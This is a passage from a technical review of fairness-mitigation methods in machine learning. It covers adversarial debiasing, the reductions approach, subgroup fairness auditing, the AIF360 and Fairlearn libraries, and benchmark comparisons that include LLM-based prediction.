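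Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and both error rates became nearly equal for women and men, mostly because the predictor made more mistakes. It labelled 195 more women as high earners, but the number of correct positive decisions for women rose by only 2. Among men, it missed 222 more high earners, although it also made 164 fewer false positives. The gap in missed high earners therefore closed almost entirely because the predictor missed more men.

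As calculated earlier, randomly changing the same baseline's decisions would give exact equality at 83.6% accuracy. Adversarial training lost less accuracy but left small gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that neither gap is statistically significant, but for false negatives this is weak evidence of equality because the test data contain so few high-earning women.

### What the guarantee assumes

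The proof that the method achieves its criterion has two steps. In the first, Zhang and colleagues assume that both models converge, that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, and that the predictor can give everyone the same score. They also assume that the adversary has a setting that makes no use of the score and does as well as any guess made without it. Under these assumptions, the trained adversary predicts no better with the score than it could without it.

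The second step assumes an adversary powerful enough to find the best possible guess. If the score still depended on A, the adversary could use it to push its loss below the level it can reach from the group proportions alone. Since the loss does not fall below that level, the score must be independent of A. The argument for equalized odds is the same, except that the adversary also uses the actual outcome, with or without the score. A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a linear adversary can rule out only linear relationships between the score and A.

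Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most neural networks violate the conditions on the loss. The theorem also assumes convergence, which is the main practical difficulty.

### Unstable training

"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" reports that training got stuck in local minima, often producing models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Results improved when α, the weight on the adversary's loss, grew with the square root of the number of training steps and the step size shrank in inverse proportion to that number. The paper still calls the training "touchy" because poor settings make it diverge quickly.

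Documentation for later software mostly offers advice on managing the problem. AllenNLP's *adversarial bias mitigator*, part of a library for language processing, recommends small steps for both models and, for the adversary, small initial weights and a higher learning rate. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to an open-source fairness library, recommends training slowly, validating often and stopping as soon as the results are acceptable. In its example of what can go wrong, a model trained with default settings and demographic parity as the goal predicted a low income for 97.9% of women and 48.5% of men in the Adult dataset. That 49-point gap is more than twice the 19-point gap in the raw labels.

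Tuning helped, but not reliably. The guide's tuned run had a disparity of 12.7 points in the opposite direction, with women now more likely than men to get a prediction of high income. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* reports a disparity of 3.3 points from a run with nearly the same settings. Accuracy was 80.1% in the first run and 80.6% in the second, compared with about 76% for predicting a low income for everybody.

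Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments with in-processing methods on tables, images and text. For adversarial debiasing, they used gradient reversal, a common way to stabilise training that flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the predictor. Its results were still scattered, with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and disparity. Its strength setting was also hard to use, whereas a higher setting generally lowered disparity in the other methods. The best overall trade-offs came from a simpler approach that penalises statistical dependence between predictions and A, although it did less well on images. Standard gradient reversal has no projection term, so these experiments do not test the exact 2018 update. A method that applied an adversary to an internal representation had the steadiest disparity during training, so adversaries are not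 always unstable.

### Putting a price on disparity

The method of Agarwal and colleagues is a reduction, meaning it converts a new problem into a series of problems that existing software can solve. Here, each of those problems is ordinary training on weighted examples, with no second network needed.

The developer first writes the criterion as linear constraints. Demographic parity with a tolerance of ε requires, for every group a,

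P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1) ≤ ε

P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ ε

Equalized odds has the same form, with each probability also conditional on the actual outcome. Predictive parity does not have this form, because it compares accepted people, and who is accepted depends on the classifier.

The next step combines error and constraints in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (vₖ(Q) − ε)

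Q is the classifier, err(Q) is its error rate, vₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k, and λₖ is a multiplier of zero or more. The aim is to find the Q that minimises L when the multipliers are set to maximise it. If Q violated a constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier would increase L without limit, so the solution has to satisfy every constraint. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at B, which permits slight violations.

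They find the solution by simulating a repeated game. In each round, a learner trains the classifier that minimises L for the current penalty weights, and a second player raises the weights on the constraints that this classifier violates. The game ends when neither player could improve its result by more than a small chosen amount, given the other's average choice so far. In the first round, the weights on the two opposite constraints for each group cancel out, so the learner trains on the original data.

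Suppose two groups are of equal size and the first classifier favours one of them. The second player responds with a net penalty of 0.1 on the favoured group's acceptance rate and −0.1 on the other's. Dividing these by each group's share of the data, 0.5, gives a penalty of 0.2 for each positive prediction in the favoured group and a reward of 0.2 for each one in the other, compared with a penalty of 1 for an ordinary mistake.

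| Example | Cost of predicting negative | Cost of predicting positive | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured group, actual positive | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Favoured group, actual negative | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other group, actual positive | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Other group, actual negative | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each example's weight is the difference between the losses for accepting and rejecting it, since only that difference affects which prediction is better. Training the next classifier therefore puts more weight on avoiding false positives in the favoured group and missed positives in the other. If the classifier still favours the same group, the penalty for accepting that group's members rises. A penalty above 1 would make rejection the lower-loss prediction even for actual positives in the favoured group, and the method would then train on them as negatives, much as massaging does. Reweighing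 also sets weights by group and label, but it computes them once from the data, while the reductions method keeps adjusting them based on the disparity of the classifiers it has trained.

### A mixture of classifiers

The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. A single classifier that meets the constraints may not exist, or may be less accurate than a mixture. If one classifier favours men by 6 percentage points and another favours women by 4, using the first for 40% of decisions and the second for 60% gives an average disparity of zero. Mixing also makes the set of achievable error rates and acceptance rates convex, which ensures that the game has a solution. The drawback is that two people with identical records can get different decisions.

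Developers who want a fixed rule can use grid search instead. They try a range of penalties and rewards, train one classifier for each setting, and pick the one with the best balance of accuracy and disparity. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over only one number, because the penalty for one group determines the reward for the other, and equalized odds requires two. With four groups, they require three and six numbers, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation. Where the search was feasible, it sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but did about as well as the full method on test data.

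The mixture has a statistical guarantee. Its error rate exceeds the lowest possible under the constraints by an amount that typically shrinks with 1/√n, where n is the size of the whole training set. The bound on a group's remaining disparity shrinks with 1/√nₐ, where nₐ is the size of that group, so a group with a hundredth as many records as another has a bound about ten times as wide. For equalized odds, nₐ counts only people with the same outcome, so the bound is widest for small groups in which that outcome is rare. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, which practical algorithms do not always do.

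### Tests against earlier methods

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighing, relabelling and group-specific cut-offs on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and a study of American law students who took the bar exam. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, and held back a quarter of each dataset for testing.

Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. Relabelling was often less accurate and left more disparity than an available alternative. Reweighing gave efficient trade-offs but often left substantial disparity. Cut-offs reduced disparity to a level indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar disparity. The reductions method matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty.

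All the classifiers used A as an input, to make the comparison with the cut-offs fair. The tests therefore provide little evidence about accuracy when A is unavailable at decision time, although the ability to work without it is one of the method's main advantages.

### Gaps hidden in intersections

Both 2018 methods equalise results only across the groups that the developer lists. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail. In its example, the population is half black and half white, each half is evenly split between men and women, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women.

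| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women accepted | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes accepted | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex yet reject every black woman and every white man. Treating each intersection as its own group solves the problem for two attributes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A developer also cannot require equality for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a classifier gets wrong always form a subgroup with a 100% error rate.

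Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define, such as a weighted sum above a cut-off. They also weight each gap by the subgroup's size. For false positives, they multiply the difference between the subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the share of the population that is both in the subgroup and actually negative. This product must stay below a limit, γ.

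Finding the worst subgroup is a learning problem, equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. It is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard learning algorithms can often solve it in practice. Kearns and colleagues therefore replace the second player in the reductions game with an auditor, which searches in each round for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. The learner then trains against all the subgroups found so far.

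They tested the method on data about 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes, mostly racial. The task was to identify the 30% of communities with the most violent crime. The resulting classifiers ranged from about 12% error with a weighted gap of 0.025 to about 21% error with no gap. Predicting low crime everywhere gives 30% error, so full subgroup equality halved the classifier's advantage over that rule. Most runs needed 6,000 to 8,000 rounds to settle.

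Intermediate targets raised error less. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, cut the weighted gap on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%. If a subgroup's actual negatives make up 10% of the population, this reduces a 26-point gap to less than 5 points. They also ran a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method that equalised false positive rates for each attribute separately. On three of four datasets, it left much larger subgroup gaps than the auditor's method did. On the fourth, which covered law students, equality on single attributes brought subgroup equality with almost no further adjustment.

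The auditor's method did not always converge, and on a sample of Adult it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues measured all their results on the training data, with at most 2,053 records per dataset, so the experiments do not show whether the subgroup gaps stay small for new people. Because the constraint weights each gap by subgroup size, a limit of 0.005 still allows a 50-point gap in a subgroup whose actual negatives make up 1% of the population.

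## Software toolkits and comparative tests, 2018 to 2026

The methods described so far began as separate research projects, so a developer who wanted to try several had to find or write code for each. In September 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a free Python library that collects many of these methods. Microsoft researchers began a second library, Fairlearn, and presented it in a technical report in 2020. Shared code also made large comparisons practical. In one comparison of 11,000 models, separate cut-offs for each group, perhaps the simplest approach, did as well as any other method tested.

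### What the two libraries contain

The table combines the lists of methods in Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, and Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), *BiMi Sheets*.

| Stage | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing, learned fair representations, optimized preprocessing, disparate impact remover | Correlation remover |
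| In-processing | Adversarial debiasing, reductions, Kearns and colleagues' subgroup method, prejudice remover, meta fair classifier | Reductions, adversarial mitigation |
| Post-processing | Equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds, reject option classification, deterministic reranking | Threshold optimizer |

AIF360 contains a broad range of published algorithms and about 70 measures of disparity, and uses its own data format. Das and colleagues describe a project on the Metropolitan Police's use of force that shows what a user has to supply. The developer converted the records into an AIF360 dataset and specified the label column, the favourable label value, the protected attribute (ethnicity), and the privileged and unprivileged groups. Reweighing then took two lines of code.

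Fairlearn has fewer methods, and they work with scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. The user supplies a scikit-learn model, the data and a separate column of group memberships, and does not have to label any group as privileged. Much of the maintenance goes into this compatibility, the focus of Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* release in December 2024. According to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.4.0 Release Notes* (2021), AIF360 took its two reductions algorithms from Fairlearn.

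IBM handed AIF360 to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and Fairlearn is now a community project. The latest AIF360 version on the piwheels page *aif360* is 0.6.1, from April 2024, and PyPI's *Release files for aif360 0.6.1* still showed it as current in May 2026. Fairlearn's releases are more recent. The piwheels page *fairlearn* lists version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already had a page for 0.15.0 that month. A library that goes two years without a release may stop working with newer versions of its dependencies.

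### How developers use them

In March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 actually used one. About 71% of those were tutorials or explorations, and only 60 addressed a real-world problem such as credit approval.

Das and colleagues classified the mitigation methods in these 60 projects as 44.8% in-processing, 37.9% pre-processing and 17.2% post-processing. Those shares match 13, 11 and 5 cases out of 29, so they are probably based on very few projects. A table in the same study gives counts of 25, 16 and 8. Both sets of figures rank the three types in the same order, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

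The study covers only public code, so it gives no evidence about the private systems of banks or employers. Its closest evidence of deployment comes from two infrastructure tools. KServe, which runs trained models as online services, uses AIF360, and PyCaret, which automates model building, uses Fairlearn. This does not show that anyone has applied a mitigation method in a system that makes real decisions.

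To find out what people struggle with, Das and colleagues collected 989 issue reports and 3,223 comments from the libraries' GitHub pages and used software to sort them by topic. A third of the posts concerned datasets, 20% asked for or gave opinions, and 12% dealt with the design of features. People asked which measure suits a given case, how to handle several protected attributes at once and how to install the software. Das and colleagues conclude that users lack expertise in choosing methods and checking the results. The percentages only weakly support this conclusion, because the posts also include maintainers' discussions about running their projects.

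Poor documentation is part of the problem. Defrance and colleagues checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five packages. For 11 of AIF360's 13 methods, they found no statement of whether the method handles more than two groups. For reweighing, they found no description of the general approach, the fairness criterion or the strength of any guarantee.

They propose a standard information sheet for each method, called a BiMi Sheet (for "bias mitigation"). It has six parts:

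- the name, authors, version and licence
- what the method changes, and for which tasks and types of data
- where it intervenes, and which models it works with
- the fairness criterion, the kinds of protected attribute it accepts, and whether it guarantees the criterion, lets the user adjust its strength or does neither
- the programming language and compatible packages
- the datasets on which people have tested it, with the results

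Defrance and colleagues have put 24 sheets about bias-reduction methods on a searchable website. A sheet for reweighing, for example, would list the need for a model that accepts weighted examples, and a sheet for most post-processing methods would list the need for a model that outputs probabilities. Readers can use the sheets to rule out methods that do not fit a project, but choosing among the rest requires evidence about how well they work.

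### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Friedler and colleagues found in 2019 that the results of fairness methods change with how researchers prepare the data and split it into training and test sets, so a small lead in one test may disappear in another. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two further problems with comparative tests. Both had made group-specific cut-offs, a method Hardt co-invented, look worse than they are.

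The first error is to compare methods at different degrees of strictness. Researchers usually applied the 2016 method to make error rates exactly equal, while most competing methods leave a gap. A gap usually permits higher accuracy, so the competing methods had an advantage. Cruz and Hardt removed this advantage with a linear program that lets the groups' true positive rates, and their false positive rates, differ by up to a chosen tolerance. A small tolerance can also make random decisions unnecessary. In their example, exact equality requires random decisions for some groups, but with a tolerance of 5 percentage points every group can use the best rates its own scores allow.

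The second error is to compare methods that start from different models. If a new method uses a strong model and the cut-offs are applied to a weak one, the new method may perform better only because its model makes better predictions. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and picks the cut-off for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring disparity. The result shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness constraint. Researchers can then compare the unprocessed model with ordinary models, or apply new cut-offs to its scores for any tolerated level of disparity.

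Suppose that model B, trained for fairness, has 80% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, while the ordinary model A has 82% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, A has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesise that A will then also be at least as accurate as B when cut-offs reduce A's gap to 5 points. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples show that this is not true of every possible model, so it needs testing on real data.

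Unprocessing should barely change an ordinary model. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a positive outcome in every group, the best cut-off is the same for each group. That cut-off equals the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative, or 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad.

### Testing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records, and a medical survey with 49,075 records. The protected attribute, A, was race. They trained logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They combined these with five fairness methods: learned fair representations, the correlation remover, the two versions of reductions, and FairGBM, a form of gradient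 boosting with fairness constraints. With the four ordinary models, this made 20 pairings.

They trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each pairing, or 1,000 models per test. They ran the census tests twice, once with four racial groups and once with two, for a total of 11 tests and 11,000 models. In each test they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one without regard to fairness, and computed cut-offs for it at tolerances 1 percentage point apart. They chose the model and its cut-offs on one part of the data and compared the results on another.

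In all 11 tests, cut-offs on that single model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. Among the competing methods, exponentiated gradient (the full version of reductions) and FairGBM gave the best trade-offs. Learned fair representations reached low disparity but lost much accuracy. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting on the income task. Computing the cut-offs usually took a few seconds once the model had scored the data.

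Fairness training can still be useful despite this result. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method produced the most accurate model.

| Task | Records | Source of the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Travel time to work | 1.4 million | Correlation remover |
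| Employment | 2.3 million | Correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Reductions (grid search) |

Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may produce better scores because they use more computing. A developer who trains only ordinary models might therefore miss out on a little accuracy. But the advantage comes from better predictions, and the developer can still set the level of disparity afterwards by adjusting the cut-offs.

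The near-optimality theorem of 2016 may explain this. Gradient boosting on large tables probably produces scores close to the true probabilities, in which case cut-offs lose very little. The explanation may not hold for images, text or small datasets, where scores can be much further from those probabilities. The medical survey was the smallest dataset, and its margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate difference.

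The comparison also used only one criterion, equalized odds, and did not include adversarial debiasing. Above all, where the law forbids using A at decision time, the result does not help a developer choose among the remaining methods.

### Newer tests of pre-processing

In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) introduced FairPrep, a testing framework built on AIF360. They applied four pre-processing methods and measured the repaired data before training any model. On the Adult dataset, reweighing removed the 19.5-point gap in positive labels, optimized preprocessing cut it to 5.0 points, learned fair representations cut it to 4.3, and the disparate impact remover left it unchanged.

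Reweighing is designed to equalize the weighted rate of favorable labels across groups on any dataset. The disparate impact remover changes the features but not the labels, so a measure of the labels cannot show its effect. Oldfield and colleagues' conclusion that the remover has little effect on its own therefore needs to be tested on trained models.

Learned fair representations cut the number of positive labels on Adult from 11,687 to 4,664, and on COMPAS from 2,795 to 161. On German credit, the method labelled all 1,000 customers as good risks, which treats groups equally but is useless to a lender. These results are consistent with the heavy loss of accuracy that Cruz and Hardt found. However, both studies used AIF360's version of the method, and Zemel and colleagues reported much better results from their own code, so the implementation or its settings may explain part of the problem.

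Oldfield and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on Adult with and without reweighing and tried cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99. Across that range, reweighing brought most disparity measures closer to zero and left balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) about the same. This result is encouraging for reweighing, the simplest of the 2009 methods, but it comes from only one model and one dataset.

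In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) test a newer pre-processing method, Correlation Tuning. It records some members of the privileged group with favourable labels as members of the other group, until group and label no longer correlate. A second version adjusts the target correlation to allow for proxies. Across ten tasks and six types of model, they report average reductions of 46.9% to 58.1% in three measures of disparity. Because the method changes only the group column, A, a classifier that does not use A would learn the same rule as before. The method therefore works only where the classifier may take A as an input.

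### Language models against conventional methods

Some researchers have tried to replace such classifiers with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They turn each record into a sentence, add a few labelled examples and ask for a prediction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight versions of this approach with eight conventional methods, including Correlation Tuning, whose inventors overlap with the team. They used Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit records, each with two protected attributes. They averaged the conventional results over four types of model and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for the prompts. These are some of the results for Adult with sex as A, with gaps in percentage points:

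| Method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rate | Gap in true positive rate | Average gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no mitigation | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Correlation Tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 11.7 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Reject option classification | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
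| Average of eight conventional methods | 83.4% | 10.8 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best-chosen examples | 81.7% | 8.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Average of eight prompting methods | 78.5% | 15.4 | 10.3 | 8.5 |

Across all six tasks, the conventional methods had 48% to 60% less disparity on average, depending on the measure, and 11.1% higher accuracy. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 comparisons of disparity and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance.

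Results varied widely around the averages, though. On this task, the prompting method that used clustering and a genetic search to choose its 16 examples came close to equalized-odds post-processing. But it did badly on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, leaving a 15.5-point gap in acceptance rates, compared with 2.4 points for post-processing, at slightly lower accuracy.

Larger models did not change the overall result. On the two Adult tasks, the conventional methods were significantly better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 46 of 56 comparisons. Stronger models have appeared since. Fine-tuning, which trains the language model on the whole training set, helped more than using a larger model. Fine-tuned models had significantly better predictive performance than the conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons, but significantly lower disparity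 in none of 18. Each run cost about $8 and took about an hour, whereas a logistic regression can learn the same task in seconds.

The conventional results also depend heavily on the fairness criterion. Adversarial debiasing cut the gap in acceptance rates from 18.1 points to 4.8 but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, it increased the gap in acceptance rates from 28.4 points to 34.8. Equalized-odds post-processing had the smallest average gap in error rates on Adult but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

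That loss does not contradict Cruz and Hardt, because Li and colleagues tested post-processing only at full strictness, which is the first of the two errors. Nobody has yet compared Correlation Tuning and the other recent methods with group-specific cut-offs at equal tolerance. The choice of data is another weakness. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because other researchers had found serious measurement errors in it, and German credit because it is small, dates from the 1970s and does not reliably record sex.

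### When the population changes

Developers correct a model on past data and then apply it to new people, who may differ. Li and colleagues found a version of this problem when they examined why earlier studies of language models had reported better results. Those studies had used artificial test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and of positive and negative outcomes. Li and colleagues tested the same prompting methods on a balanced sample of 512 people from the Adult dataset and on another 512 in natural proportions. The average gap in acceptance rates rose from about 5 points in the balanced sample to 13 in the natural one. The gap in true positive rates rose by 49.7% and the average gap in error rates by 36.2%.

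Much of the first increase arises because the share of high earners differs between women and men. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 8% for both sexes. If half of each group are high earners, it accepts 34% of each. In Adult, about 11% of women and 30% of men are high earners, so the same classifier accepts 14% of women and 24% of men, a gap of 10 points, even though its error rates are the same for both. A model that meets demographic parity in one population can therefore fail it in another only because the groups' outcome rates differ there.

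Equalized odds is safer against this change because true and false positive rates do not depend on how common each outcome is. The increase in the true positive gap that Li and colleagues measured came entirely from the tests with race as A. A natural sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so chance could explain much of the increase.

Equalized odds gives no such protection if the link between features and outcomes changes, for example when a job title comes to mean something different. The medical survey in Cruz and Hardt's study tests this only slightly, because its training and test data are a year or so apart and many models are used for much longer. They trained on two panels from 2015 and early 2016 and tested on the next panel, from 2016, and cut-offs still matched or beat the other methods. A developer with fresh outcome data can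 recompute cut-offs in seconds, while the reductions method would have to train a series of classifiers again.
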